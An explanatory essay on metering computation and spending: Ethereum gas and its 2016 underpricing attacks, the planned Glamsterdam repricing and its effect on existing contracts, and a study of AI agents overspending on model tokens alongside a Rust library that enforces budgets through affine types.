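WebAssembly is a portable bytecode that browsers and servers use to run other people's code safely. Wasmtime, which runs WebAssembly programs, can give each guest program an amount of fuel. By default, most instructions use one unit and a few use none. The count is deterministic, so the same program with the same inputs and fuel stops at the same place on any machine. Fuel measures time only roughly, because a division uses as much as an addition. It also excludes work that the guest requests from the host program, unless the host deducts fuel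 for it. Wasmtime checks the fuel when the guest enters a function or repeats a loop, so a guest may run a few instructions past its limit. When the fuel runs out, Wasmtime stops the guest or pauses it to let the host take over, but it does not undo anything the guest has already done, such as sending an email through the host. Wasmtime also offers a faster, clock-based alternative that is not deterministic.

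Solana, another blockchain, counts compute units. A simple bytecode instruction uses one, and built-in services such as hashing have their own rates. The count must be deterministic, because validators have to agree on whether a transaction succeeded. A transaction may request up to 1.4 million units. If it needs more than it requested, it fails and its changes are discarded, but the sender still pays the fee. Unlike an Ethereum contract, a Solana program cannot give a program it calls a smaller allowance, because all programs in a transaction draw on one counter. If the called program fails, the whole transaction fails, so the caller needs no reserve of units to handle the failure. The basic fee depends on the number of signatures, and an optional priority fee depends on the units requested, so requesting more units than needed can cost money, as on Monad.

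### The money that gas does not count

Sending ether from one person's account to another uses 21,000 gas, whether the amount is 0.001 ether or 1,000. At 0.5 gwei per unit of gas, the fee is 0.0000105 ether in both cases. The amount is a separate field in the transaction, and Ethereum requires only that the sender's account hold enough to cover the amount and the fee.

Contracts can also move other assets, such as blockchain tokens. The gas used by a token transfer depends on which storage slots the contract reads and writes, and hardly at all on the amount transferred, so a low gas limit doesn't protect against a large loss. Ethereum undoes any transaction that runs out of gas, so the transactions that drained the DAO must have stayed within their gas limits.

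A gas limit also applies to only one transaction. An agent that controls an account can send a hundred orders, each costing 0.000026 ether in gas, and spend 0.0026 ether in total without any transaction exceeding its limit. The protocol's only cap on the total ether spent is the account's balance, so an owner who wants a budget of 0.001 ether can give the agent a separate account holding no more than that.

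## Mispriced gas: the 2016 attacks and the 2026 repricing

Gas protects validators only to the extent that the gas charged for each operation reflects the work it requires. If the charge is far too low, a transaction can stay within its gas limit and still keep every computer on the network busy for a minute.

Let tᵢ be the longest time that operation i can take and pᵢ its price in gas. A block with a gas limit of G can then take as long as

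G × max(tᵢ / pᵢ)

to check, where the maximum is over all operations. Most blocks take far less, because most programs mix many kinds of operation, but an attacker can fill a block with the worst one.

### Fifty thousand lookups in one transaction

In September 2016 an attacker used `EXTCODESIZE`, an operation that returns the size of another contract's code. *Broken Metre*, Perez and Livshits's study of attacks on Ethereum's metering, notes that the operation cost only 20 gas at the time, although it has to read the state. The state is the record of all current accounts, balances, contract code and contract storage. Every node (a computer that checks the blockchain) keeps the state in a database.

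Such reads are slow because of how Ethereum stores accounts. Swende and Szilagyi (2021) explain in *Dodging a bullet* that the accounts are the leaves of a large tree, and that finding one takes eight or nine database lookups, each of which may need several disk operations. A hash of the address determines the path through the tree, so even neighbouring addresses end up far apart, which is the worst case for a database.

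Swende and Szilagyi give a simple loop that exploits this. Each pass takes the amount of gas left, treats that number as an address, looks up the size of the code there and discards the answer. Because the amount of gas left keeps falling, every pass looks up a different address. At 2016 prices a pass cost 36 gas, including 16 for the instructions other than the lookup, so a transaction with a limit of 2 million gas could make more than 50,000 passes.

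The Ethereum Foundation reported at the time that the attacker's blocks took as long as 20 to 60 seconds to check, when a new block was due about every 14 seconds. The network produced blocks at a half to a third of its usual rate. The nodes still agreed on every result, and the attacker paid for all the gas.

Another attack used `SUICIDE`, an operation that deletes a contract and sends its ether to an address the caller chooses. The operation was free, even when the address was new and every node had to create an account for it. The attacker added millions of empty accounts to the state, and nodes had to store them until a later upgrade removed them.

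Buterin's proposal, which also introduced the 63/64 rule, raised the prices in October 2016. `EXTCODESIZE` went from 20 to 700 gas, so the same transaction could make only about 2,760 passes. Deleting a contract had been free but now cost 5,000 gas, plus 25,000 if the deletion created an account. Ethereum has had to raise the price of reading state several times since, because a larger tree takes longer to search.

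| Operation | Before the attacks | October 2016 | December 2019 | April 2021, first touch | Glamsterdam, first touch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the size of a contract's code | 20 | 700 | 700 | 2,600 | 3,100 |
| Read an account's balance | 20 | 400 | 700 | 2,600 | 3,000 |
| Read a storage slot | 50 | 200 | 800 | 2,100 | 2,100 |

### Measuring the gap between price and work

Chen and colleagues (2017) tested the 2016 prices in *An Adaptive Gas Cost Mechanism for Ethereum to Defend Against Under-Priced DoS Attacks* by running the operations in an emulator and measuring the resources each one used. They found these prices were still inaccurate, and argued that any fixed list of prices may leave something for an attacker to exploit. They proposed raising an operation's price automatically when contracts run it much more often than usual. This would have caught the 2016 loop, but it would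 also have made the cost of a transaction harder to predict. Ethereum has kept fixed prices.

In *Empirically Analyzing Ethereum's Gas Mechanism*, Yang, Murray and colleagues (2019) compared gas with execution time on two machines, using nanosecond-timed traces of real transactions. Gas poorly reflected the time needed to read and write data. Gas prices also put nodes with modest hardware at a disadvantage, which matters because ordinary people are meant to be able to run nodes.

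Perez and Livshits replayed months of Ethereum's history and found little correlation between a transaction's gas and the processor time and memory it used. They then searched for the worst case with a genetic algorithm, which kept the slowest contracts from each round and recombined them for the next. The contracts it found were on the order of a hundred times slower than typical ones for the same gas.

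In October 2019 Perez and two security researchers, Hubert Ritzdorf and Matthias Egli, turned this work into a practical attack and reported it to Ethereum's bug bounty programme. They tested it with 10 million gas on Geth and Parity, two of the client programs that nodes run. The attack took about 38 seconds on Geth and 50 on Parity using `EXTCODESIZE` at 700 gas, and about 70 and 90 seconds using a similar operation that then cost 400 gas. The times differ by nearly the same factor as the prices, which suggests that both operations caused about the same work per call and that 700 gas was also far too low.

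### Charging before the lookup

According to Swende and Szilagyi, the developers kept the problem quiet for a year and a half while they looked for a remedy. In February 2020 they proposed a penalty for every lookup that finds nothing. But a node can detect a failed lookup only after doing it. If the program has too little gas left for the penalty, it stops, and the node has done work that nobody fully paid for. An attacker could put each lookup in a nested call, let that call fail, and continue from the outer one. Szilagyi found that this limited the effective penalty to about 800 gas, and the developers dropped the idea.

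The penalty has the same weakness as any meter that checks past spending. Ethereum's Berlin upgrade of April 2021 instead introduced the higher charge for first touches. A node checks a list in memory to see whether a touch is the first, so it can charge the full price before reading from disk. The change raised net gas costs by less than 1%, because programs often touch the same data repeatedly.

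Geth's developers also made the lookups faster by adding a snapshot, a second copy of the state in a flat list, so that the client could find an account without going through the tree. The copy took an extra 25 gigabytes of disk space. Swende and Szilagyi measured how long an attack using 25 million gas took with each change.

| | Without the snapshot | With the snapshot |
|---|---|---|
| Before Berlin | 14.3 seconds | 1.5 seconds |
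| After Berlin | about 3.1 seconds | about 0.3 seconds |

Berlin raised pᵢ and the snapshot lowered tᵢ, together reducing the attack's effect about fiftyfold. Before then, an attack would have been quite affordable. Swende and Szilagyi put the price of a full block of 15 million gas at 1.5 ether, at 100 gwei per unit of gas.

### Why one price list cannot protect two resources

The `EXTCODESIZE` attack made blocks slow to process, while the `SUICIDE` attack filled storage with new accounts. A slow block delays the network once, but a new account takes up space on every node for years. Ethereum has charged for both processing and storage in gas and capped them with the same block gas limit.

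Suppose a network can handle one second of computing and 100 kilobytes of new storage per block. Assume for simplicity that hashing uses no storage and storing data takes no time. If the block's gas limit is 1,000, the right charges seem to be 1 gas per millisecond of hashing and 10 gas per kilobyte stored. A full block of only hashing then takes one second, and a full block of only storage adds 100 kilobytes.

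But a block that divides its gas equally gets half a second of hashing and 50 kilobytes of storage, although the network could handle twice as much of each. Halving the price of storage to 5 gas would give the mixed block its 100 kilobytes, but a storage-only block could then add 200 kilobytes, twice what the network can handle. Any single limit either wastes capacity in mixed blocks or fails to protect one of the resources.

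Faster computers make this worse. If validators can do three times as much hashing per second, the network could raise the gas limit to 3,000. At 10 gas per kilobyte, blocks could also add three times as much storage, even though disks are no larger. The gas charge per kilobyte would have to triple to keep storage growing at the same rate as before.

The original prices work for every mixture if each resource has a separate limit of 1,000 gas. A block can then contain up to one second of hashing and, at the same time, up to 100 kilobytes of storage.

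### What Glamsterdam will charge

Ethereum's developers want to raise the block gas limit substantially, and the planned Glamsterdam upgrade is meant to make this safe. *Soldøgn Interop Recap* (Beiko, 2026) reports that at a meeting on Svalbard in the spring of 2026, they agreed on a minimum of 200 million gas per block after the upgrade. In November 2025, the developer Marius van der Wijden had argued that new gas prices were the most important change to include. Nodes could run some operations at more than 3 billion gas per second, but others at only about 50 million. At those rates, a 200-million-gas block would take about 4 seconds to run if it contained only the slowest operations, and less than 0.07 seconds if it contained only the fastest.

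Two proposals change the prices for state. (EIP stands for Ethereum Improvement Proposal.) EIP-8037 raises the cost of creating state and counts it separately, as "state gas". EIP-8038 raises the cost of using state that already exists. Silva and Dietrichs (2025), in *EIP-8007*, a directory of the planned price changes, list these among others:

| Operation | Current gas | Planned gas | Counted as |
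|---|---|---|---|
| Create a storage slot | 20,000 | 97,920 | state |
| Create an account by calling it | 25,000 | 183,600 | state |
| Store a contract's code, per byte | 200 | 1,530 | state |
| Write to a storage slot for the first time in a transaction | 2,800 | 10,000 | execution |
| Touch an account for the first time | 2,600 | 3,000 | execution |

The state prices all come from one figure, 1,530 gas per byte. A storage slot counts as 64 bytes and an account as 120, which gives the 97,920 and 183,600 in the table. A block of 200 million gas could add at most a megabyte of contract code at the current price of 200 gas per byte, and about 131 kilobytes at the new price.

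Each block has separate totals for state gas and execution gas, and is full when either total reaches the limit. This is the two-meter arrangement from the example, except that only creating state has its own meter. Computing, reading state and sending data still share the execution meter. The developers declined EIP-8011, which would have metered more resources separately.

A transaction will still have a single gas limit. Reactive Network's *Glamsterdam Gives Ethereum a Second Gas Meter* explains that the protocol divides this limit into a normal budget and a reserve for state charges. Those charges draw on the reserve first, then on the normal budget. The cap of 16,777,216 gas per transaction will apply only to execution gas. If it also covered state gas, nobody could create a contract larger than about 11,000 bytes, less than half the size Ethereum allows today.

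The shop order that uses 52,000 gas under current rules would need more than 130,000 after the repricing, mostly for its new storage slot. It would fail with the customer's old gas limit of 60,000. The fee in ether may not rise as much, because a higher block gas limit could lower the base fee.

Glamsterdam also closes a loophole involving refunds. A block currently counts a transaction's gas after subtracting refunds, so its transactions can use more gas than the block's limit. Swende and Szilagyi warned in 2021 that an attacker could use refunds to make a block up to twice as slow. Under another proposal, EIP-7778, the sender still gets the refund, but the block counts the execution gas in full.

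### EIP-7904: from forty slow operations to no change

Developers also planned to reprice computation, such as arithmetic and cryptography, in EIP-7904. Van der Wijden ranked it among the crucial proposals, but warned that the numbers were not yet reliable. In December 2025 developers dropped its planned price cuts to reduce risk and testing, according to EtherWorld's *Highlights from the All Core Developers Execution (ACDE) Call #226*. EIP-7904 would now only raise the prices of operations that ran at less than 60 million gas per second.

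Silva (2026), in *Compute operations to reprice in EIP-7904*, used 237,733 test runs on five clients to find operations that needed repricing. The target speed was 60 million gas per second, three times what Ethereum could then count on. Forty operations fell below the target on at least one client.

In most cases, however, only one client was slow. Subtraction ran at 29 million gas per second on Besu, but at 123 million or more on every other client. A higher price would have charged every user for a weakness in one program. Silva therefore proposed raising an operation's price only if the second-slowest client also ran it at below 72 million gas per second. Twelve operations met that condition, most of them cryptographic. For the other 28, Silva recommended asking the clients' developers to make them faster, and Besu's team was already working on its arithmetic.

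By June 2026 the list was empty. Another part of Glamsterdam, EIP-7928, adds to each block a record of the state that its transactions touch. Clients can use this record to work out which transactions don't depend on one another and run them in parallel. Silva and Dietrichs report that when the researchers repeated the benchmarks on clients with these improvements, every compute operation they examined ran at 100 million gas per second or more at its current price. EIP-7904 became a report that recommends no change, and slides from the Ethereum Foundation's *Glamsterdam repricings* (2026) mark it "not needed".

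As with Geth's snapshot, the developers reduced tᵢ instead of raising pᵢ, which spares users and existing contracts a price increase. Van der Wijden had expected the benchmarks to prompt such improvements. But the prices are now right only for nodes that run the faster software, so a client that loses these improvements could make the old attacks possible again.

Faster software doesn't help in the same way with creating state, because a new account takes up space on every node no matter how quickly the node writes it.

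### Contracts that relied on the old prices

Raising the gas charged for an operation can break existing contracts, because many contain fixed amounts of gas and their authors often cannot change them. Suppose a contract always passes 30,000 gas to another contract, which creates a storage slot. That is enough today, since creating the slot uses 22,100 gas, including the charge for first accessing it. After Glamsterdam it will use at least 100,020, so the inner call will fail every time, even if the sender gives the transaction ten times as much gas.

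Ethereum had a milder version of this problem in 2019, when the price of reading a storage slot rose from 200 to 800 gas. Some contracts could then no longer receive ether through Solidity's `transfer`, because their code needed more than the 2,300 gas that `transfer` provides. Dedaub's *Rising Gas Prices Are Threatening Our Security* found about 7,000 contracts that might fail on some path. Many recipients write to the log when they receive ether, and halving the price of that operation would have roughly halved the number of contracts at risk. The exchange Kyber moved to new contracts before the upgrade, but according to Quantstamp's *Breaking Bad Contracts*, many other developers were unaware of the change.

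For Glamsterdam, the Ethereum Foundation replayed past transactions with the new prices. The Ethereum Foundation's *Glamsterdam Repricing Impact for Smart Contract Developers* (2026) sorts the results into four groups:

- no change, which covers the large majority of transactions
- success with some difference, such as in the gas used
- failure at the original gas limit, but success at a higher one
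- failure even at a much higher gas limit

The third group needs only better estimates from wallets and other software. The fourth typically involves contracts that fix gas amounts in their code or make decisions based on how much gas remains, or transactions signed in advance with a fixed gas limit.

Such signed transactions are a standard way to create a contract at the same address on several blockchains. Developers reuse the same transaction on each one, and raising its gas limit would invalidate the signature. Ethernal, which makes blockchain software, points out that many of these transactions have limits of around 100,000 gas. They will fail on any new blockchain with Glamsterdam's prices, where creating an account alone takes 183,600 gas. Contracts already at those addresses will remain.

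Simple payments can also fail, because sending ether to an address that has no account yet will cost 204,600 gas instead of 21,000. If a wallet tries to send its whole balance to such an address and reserves only 21,000 gas for the fee, the transaction will fail.

Estimates of the damage depend heavily on the method. A replay covers only transactions that people actually sent, so it misses failures in functions that nobody has called yet, such as an emergency withdrawal. Dedaub's 2019 method could overcount, because it included every contract with a path that might fail, even if that path might never run.

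At a developers' meeting on 16 November 2026, van der Wijden estimated that, at the high end, 10,000 to 15,000 contracts could break or need an upgrade. CoinLab's *Glamsterdam could affect up to 15,000 Ethereum contracts* (2026) compares this with about 90 million contracts on Ethereum, so at most one in 6,000 would be affected. Two days later, the security firm ChainSecurity finished its own assessment, which found 200 issues. It rated none critical, 3 high, 30 medium and 167 low. According to EconoTimes' *Ethereum Sets Dec. 15 Hoodi Test After Glamsterdam Review Finds 200 Issues* (2026), 24 of the issues require a contract upgrade or a move to a new contract, and configuration changes can address most of the others.

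These figures are consistent, because one issue can affect thousands of copies of the same contract. Neither measures the money at risk, and a single contract that cannot release its customers' deposits would matter more than thousands of abandoned ones.

### Status in December 2026

*EIP-7773* (Beiko, Stokes and colleagues, 2024), the official list of changes, lists both EIP-8037 and EIP-8038 as scheduled for the Glamsterdam upgrade. The upgrade has been live on Sepolia, a public test network, since 6 October 2026. It was due to reach Hoodi on 26 October, but the Ethereum Foundation's *Protocol Announcements* (2026) page records that it was postponed on 22 October. The developers wanted to investigate how EIP-8037 would affect existing contracts.

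Chowdhary reports that the developers decided on 26 November to go ahead without changing the protocol. On 15 December, Hoodi will switch to the new rules and raise its block gas limit to 200 million. The developers have not set a date for the main network, where the current prices still apply.

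## Token Budgets: reported overspending and a budget that cannot be copied

The Ethereum protocol fixes the price of every operation, so a node can determine the price before running the operation. A program that calls a language model can determine the cost only from the reply, in which the provider reports how many model tokens it counted, and by then the program's owner already owes the money.

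Khan collected public reports of agents that overspent under these conditions and wrote a Rust library that makes a budget an affine value. The compiler then prevents one cause of overspending, the accidental reuse of a budget. The dollar cap still depends on arithmetic at run time and on good cost estimates.

### Sixty-three incidents from public bug reports

Khan looked for incidents on GitHub, where most open-source projects keep their code. Khan selected 21 projects that carried a label for agent software, had at least 1,000 stars (GitHub's form of bookmark) in January 2026, and either offered some kind of budget option or had a bug report about runaway spending. They included LangChain, AutoGPT, CrewAI and Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. Khan then searched the projects' bug reports for words such as "budget", "infinite loop" and "runaway".

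The catalogue includes reports that gave a loss in dollars or model tokens, explained how the overspending happened, or contained an admission by the project's maintainers that the problem was general. It has 110 entries from 2023 to April 2026. Khan counts 63 as confirmed incidents, in which a user reported actual overspending. The other 47 consist of 28 admissions by maintainers that a budget feature was missing or broken, 14 requests for such a feature, and 5 borderline cases.

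Khan sorted all 110 entries by mechanism:

| Mechanism | Entries | Frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Retry loops | 27 | 12 |
| Poor visibility of costs | 22 | 9 |
| Growing context | 13 | 7 |
| Growing storage | 13 | 5 |
| No working budget feature | 12 | 6 |
| Delegation to several agents | 11 | 6 |
| Settings that never reach the provider | 6 | 3 |
| Images and other media | 6 | 2 |

In a retry loop, an agent repeats an action that keeps failing for the same reason, and each attempt involves a paid model call.

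Growing context is less obvious. A model keeps no memory between calls, so an agent usually resends the whole conversation with each call. If every turn adds 1,000 model tokens, the twentieth call sends 20,000, and the first twenty calls together send 210,000. Forty calls send 820,000, so twice as many turns cost almost four times as much. Anthropic charges a tenth of the normal rate for text it has recently stored, which lowers the total but doesn't change this pattern.

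A single call can also be too large. One LangChain user's program sent an image as a string of characters, which came to 254,201 model tokens, about 31 times what the model could accept. In the framework Mastra, a component that observes the agent's work sent up to 2 million model tokens to a model in one call.

Few reports give a loss in money. In the largest, a user reported about 2,000 euros ($2,150) of unintended spending, which makes up most of the catalogue's total. Another user spent $235 in four days on Claude Code because of a loop in compaction, where the software has the model summarise a conversation that has grown too long. The developers fixed that bug within two days, but a later report of the same kind of loop linked to at least ten others, all from August to December 2025.

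Khan found no case where someone prevented the overspending before a user paid for it. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a user whose budget worked would have had nothing to report.

### Why the catalogue can't give a rate

The catalogue shows that overspending has recurred in projects with different developers and code. As Khan acknowledges, it doesn't show how often agents overspend. Khan chose the projects partly because they had reports of overspending, and nobody knows how many runs finished without overspending. The number of entries rose from 18 in 2023 to 25 in 2024 and 52 in 2025, but far more people were using agents by then. The catalogue also leaves out closed products such as Cursor and Replit Agent.

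To check the selection, Khan took 20 popular agent projects without filtering them for budget problems. Khan read 186 of their 3,461 bug reports in some detail and found 63 that qualified, coincidentally the same number as before, spread over 12 of the 20 projects. The problem is therefore not confined to projects found by the original search terms. This check is weaker than the main catalogue, though, because Khan did all the coding alone and read only the title and first comment of more than half of the 63.

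For the main catalogue, a second reader, Zahid Hussain, labelled the entries without seeing Khan's labels. The choices were fixed bug, unfixed bug, maintainer's comment and feature request. The two readers agreed in 101 of 113 comparisons, or 89.4%. Two people who labelled at random, with the same overall proportions, would still agree about 35% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

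The agreement score is 0.837, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. This supports the labels, but it doesn't directly support the figure of 63 confirmed incidents. 82 of the 110 entries are labelled as bugs, and Khan reached 63 through a separate grouping that can't be recomputed from the labels.

Agreement on the mechanisms was much lower, with a kappa of 0.44. The readers agreed reliably only on poor visibility of costs (0.78) and media (0.65). Many incidents fit several mechanisms. In one, a framework ignored a user's setting for the maximum number of retries, so the incident counts as both a retry loop and a setting that never reached the provider. The counts in the table are therefore rough, and Khan calls the eight mechanisms exploratory. In one passage, perhaps left over from an earlier draft, Khan contradicts the agreement figures by writing that no second reader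 coded the mechanisms.

### The $47,000 loop

Khan doesn't mention the most widely repeated story of this kind, in which two of four agents kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days and their owners noticed only when a $47,000 bill arrived. A freeCodeCamp tutorial presents it as fact, next to another loop that supposedly cost "between 16,000 USD and 50,000 USD" in five hours. A range that wide suggests an estimate rather than a bill.

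Anhaia's *The Agent That Spent $47K on Itself* traces the story to one article on the blogging site Medium, which the outlet Tech Startups picked up in November 2025. According to okodi's *The AI Agent That Cost $47,000 While Everyone Thought It Was Working*, the engineer who made it public was Teja Kusireddy. The fullest summary of the original article is ZenML's *Production Deployment Challenges and Infrastructure Gaps for Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025), which attributes the incident to the company GetOnStack. The Medium article also advertised GetOnStack's platform for running agents, which had built-in spending limits, and ZenML cautions readers that the article is promotional. Data Party THU's condensed repost, *What $47,000 Taught Us About Deploying Multi-Agent AI Systems*, keeps the argument that such infrastructure is essential.

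The figures don't add up either. The accounts agree on the weekly costs:

$127 + $891 + $6,240 + $18,400 = $25,658

That leaves $21,342 unexplained. okodi attributes the difference to infrastructure and computing costs that the original did not list, while Anhaia describes the whole $47,000 as payments for model calls. Neither offers evidence. If the loop ran for the last eleven days of the four weeks, it can account for at most $24,640, the total for the third and fourth weeks.

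The story has also gained details as it was retold. Anhaia notes that the agents' roles (research, analysis, verification and summary) are in the Tech Startups article but not in the Medium post, and okodi admits that the names are illustrative. In Anhaia's account, one agent sends practically the same request every time, whereas in okodi's, each exchange produces new text and new objections. Anhaia recommends stopping an agent that repeats an identical request, but this would not have caught the loop okodi describes.

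So the story rests on one account from a company that was selling the remedy, and none of the retellings includes an invoice or a log. Two agents could get stuck in this way, and the catalogue lists many cheaper loops, but the $47,000 figure is unsupported. Fortune's *This CEO was out to dinner when he caught his AI agent* (2026) describes a chief executive who noticed an agent wasting $1,000 in model tokens.

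Almost any working limit would have stopped a loop like GetOnStack's within hours. Anhaia provides one in a few lines of Python that add the cost of each reply to a total and raise an error once the total reaches a ceiling. Like any check on past spending, it can overshoot by the cost of the last call. It also keeps a separate total for each conversation, so a programmer who wants several agents to share one limit has to make sure they all use the same total.

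### A budget that the program gives up when it uses it

In Khan's library, a value of type `Budget` holds the amount left as a whole number. Khan calls the unit a "micro-cent" but defines it as $0.00001, a thousandth of a cent. A budget of 60 units is therefore $0.0006. The main operations are:

- `spend`, which takes an amount out of a budget and returns the remainder with a receipt for the amount set aside
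- `split`, which turns one budget into two that add up to the original
- `merge`, which turns two budgets into one

Each operation consumes the budgets it receives. The following program breaks that rule:

```
fn start_two(budget: Budget) -> Result<(), BudgetError> {
    let (rest, share) = budget.split(30)?;
    start_agent(share);
    start_agent(budget);
    Ok(())
}
```

Suppose `budget` holds 60 units. The second line divides it into a share of 30 and a remainder of 30, and the third line gives the share to an agent. If the fourth line ran, it would give the original 60 units to another agent, and the two agents could spend 90 units between them.

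The Rust compiler rejects the program with the error "use of moved value", because `split` has already taken ownership of `budget`. The programmer can fix this by writing `rest` in the fourth line. Copying the budget first with `budget.clone()` also fails, because the type has no such method. Khan wrote nine small programs that misuse a budget in different ways, and the compiler rejected all nine. Rust is enforcing the application rule from linear logic here, but unlike linear logic, it lets a program drop a budget unspent.

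The compiler does not check amounts, and two of Khan's own examples get them wrong. Both treat the unit as a millionth of a dollar, but Khan defines it as a hundred-thousandth. In one example, a parent agent splits off 10,000 units for a helper, and a comment in the code gives their value as $0.01 instead of $0.10. In the other, Khan calculates that 1,024 model tokens at $15 per million require a reservation of 15,360 units, but their price is $0.01536, which is 1,536 units. Programs with such mistakes still compile, and in the first example the helper gets ten times the intended allowance.

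Some code in the program could also forge a budget without the compiler catching it. Rust lets programmers mark sections as `unsafe` and use operations there that the compiler doesn't fully check. Khan's library forbids such sections in its own code, but a typical Rust agent uses more than a hundred outside libraries, any of which could contain unsafe code that creates a budget from nothing. Khan recommends checking these libraries before relying on the guarantee, but hasn't measured how much unsafe code they contain.

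### What the dollar cap depends on

The library reserves part of the budget for each model call and refuses the call if the budget can't cover it. After the reply, the program enters the usage the provider reported, which determines the refund. If the call fails, the program loses the whole reservation.

Let cᵢ be the provider's actual charge for call i, and uᵢ the charge that the program enters from the usage report. Once all calls have ended, the cap requires

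c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ ≤ u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ ≤ B

The right-hand inequality holds if no call uses more than its reservation, and the left-hand one if no report is too low. The types ensure that every reservation comes out of the same B. Everything else rests on four assumptions:

- The estimate of the input's length is at least the number of model tokens that the provider bills.
- The provider keeps to the maximum length that the caller sets for the answer.
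- The reported usage is no lower than the billed usage.
- Prices stay the same during the session.

If the estimate is too low, spending can exceed the cap even when the program handles the budget correctly. Khan tested a Python imitation of the library, with a cruder estimator, on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It spent 906 units against a cap of 540. For Anthropic's models, the Rust version doubles its basic estimate. The worst underestimate Khan observed was by a factor of 1.88, for nested tool descriptions, so doubling leaves only about 6% to spare. Khan therefore calls the estimator, not the type system, the main thing the cap depends on.

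False usage reports cause a different problem. If a call uses 20 units and the provider reports 10, the library returns 10 units too many, and the agent can spend them again. Khan cites four bug reports about missing or wrong usage figures from the framework Pydantic AI. The final figure can also be lost when a program cancels an answer midway.

To measure the effect of under-reporting, Khan simulated 1,000 sessions at each level of it, with a cap of 2,000 units and costs from real calls.

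| Share of usage that the provider reports | Sessions over the cap | Average overshoot |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 0% |
| Half | 666 | 13.9% |
| A fifth | 1,000 | 137.9% |
| A tenth | 1,000 | 354.4% |

The library cannot detect any of this, because it receives only the reports. It has no feature for comparing them with the provider's actual bills, but a program could do so from time to time. In a simulation of the one-fifth case, a comparison after every three calls brought the average overshoot down to 22.9%, though 593 of the 1,000 sessions still went over budget. A programmer can avoid the assumption by never taking refunds, but then every call counts against the budget at its full estimate.

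Models that reason before they answer can break the assumption about the answer's length. According to Khan, providers bill for this hidden reasoning, which can be 5 to 50 times as long as the visible text, but the caller's limit on the answer does not cover it. The assumption holds again if the provider offers a limit that includes the reasoning. Khan recommends using such a limit first and reserving enough to cover all of it. But the amount of reasoning varies so much that, in Khan's tests, these reservations were 12 to 40 times the actual cost.

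Spending stayed within the cap when the assumptions held. Khan ran 382 sessions with real providers, and none exceeded its budget. In another test, an agent kept retrying a database query on a budget of 2,000 units, or two cents. Five existing arrangements overspent in all 30 of their runs, while Khan's library never did. Three limited the number of steps but not the price of each step. The other two tracked spending in dollars but checked it only after each call.

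Strictly enforcing a budget can prevent an agent from starting at all. In a test on Claude Haiku 4.5 with a cap of 540 units, the framework CrewAI, limited to five iterations, spent an average of 7,532 units, about fourteen times the cap. Khan's library spent nothing, because its estimate for the first call already exceeded the budget.

### Three agents and a budget of 60

A meter that checks the budget before every call can still fail if several agents use it at once. Khan's central experiment reproduces this fault and compares ways to prevent it. A parent program starts three agents together, and each makes one call to Claude Haiku 4.5. Each call is estimated to cost 31 units but actually costs 23, and the budget is 60.

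The faulty version is in Python and keeps one shared total. Before calling the model, each agent checks whether the total plus 31 is within 60. After the reply, it adds the actual cost to the total. This looks correct, and it would be if the agents took turns. But Python switches to another agent while one waits for its reply:

1. The first agent checks 0 + 31 ≤ 60, sends its request and waits.
2. The second agent finds the total still at 0, passes the same check and sends its request.
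3. The third agent does the same.
4. The three replies arrive, and the total rises to 23, then 46, then 69.

The agents have spent 69 units on a budget of 60. In general, if k calls can be open at once and none costs more than m, this check allows total spending of up to

B + (k − 1) × m

The overshoot is zero with one agent. It could reach 62 units with the three agents here, and $3.80 with twenty agents whose calls cost up to $0.20 each.

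The usual remedy is a lock, which makes the other agents wait while one checks the total and reserves its 31 units. The Rust version instead splits the budget into three equal parts before starting the agents. Each agent owns its part, so there is no shared total to misread.

| Version | Budget | Agents that ran | Units spent | Trials over budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python without a lock | 60 | 3 | 69 | 30 of 30 |
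| Python with a lock | 60 | 1 | 23 | 0 of 30 |
| Rust with a split | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 30 |
| Rust with a split | 100 | 3 | 69 | 0 of 30 |

With the lock, the first agent reserves 31 units and leaves 29, so the program refuses the other two. With the split, each agent gets 20 units, less than the estimate of 31, so none of them runs. If the budget is 100, the split gives each agent 33 units and all three run.

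Khan set the model to give nearly the same answer every time, so the 30 trials mostly repeat one another and don't count as independent evidence. They are enough to demonstrate the fault, which follows from the order of the steps. They don't show how often real programs have it, and Khan wrote the faulty code for the experiment instead of taking it from one of the 11 delegation cases in the catalogue.

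Khan also wrote a Rust version with a shared budget behind a lock. Like the locked Python version, it admitted one agent and stayed within the 60 units. The affine type adds protection against a programmer forgetting the lock. Khan translated the faulty pattern into Rust in three ways (sharing a budget, copying it, and using it after a split), and the compiler rejected all three.

### The cost of dividing a budget in advance

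The budget of 60 would have paid for two calls, but the result was zero agents because the budget was divided equally. A programmer could avoid this without giving up affine types. The parent could split off 31 units, let one agent run, and merge the 8 unused units back into the remaining 29. The resulting 37 units are enough for a second agent, but the agents would have to run one after the other.

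A shared counter with a lock could do the same if the refused agents waited and tried again. After the first call the total is 23, and 23 + 31 = 54 fits within the budget. After the second it is 46, and 46 + 31 = 77 exceeds it. To run all three agents, a shared counter needs a budget of 77 units if they take turns and 93 if they run at the same time. Equal shares also need 93. The three calls use 69 units in total.

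The waste grows with the number of agents. If a parent divides 300 units equally among ten agents, each gets 30, which is one unit too few for a call, and all 300 stay unused. With a shared counter, the agents could make twelve calls one after another before the remainder became too small. In general, k equal shares can leave almost k × m units unused, where m is the estimate for one call, while a shared counter leaves less than m.

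Overestimates make this worse. The experiment's estimate of 31 units is only about a third above the true cost of 23, but Khan's default estimator reserves four to six times the actual cost, which would be 92 to 138 units per call. Three equal shares would then have to total 276 to 414 units to cover calls that cost 69.

Those ratios are averages, and individual calls vary widely. Over 5,190 calls, the default method reserved a mean of 6.2 times the actual cost but a median of 2.5, so a minority of calls with very high estimates must have pulled up the mean. An adaptive version lowers the median to 2.1. More uneven estimates make it harder to choose shares that leave every agent able to work.

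Equal shares do prevent agents from using up each other's money. Khan also tested a shared pool, connecting the library to Rig, a Rust framework for agents, and giving four agents $0.05 between them. They stayed within the limit, spending $0.04 in total, but made 11, 4, 6 and 2 calls because the money went to whichever agent requested it first. This would have been a poor use of the money if the fourth agent's task had been the most important.

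The pool is a shared record, so it also brings back the need for a lock, which the library's programmer has to write correctly. The types still prevent an agent from copying a reservation it has received from the pool or spending it twice. This division of work is reasonable because one carefully written lock inside a library is easier to check than a separate one in every program that uses the library.

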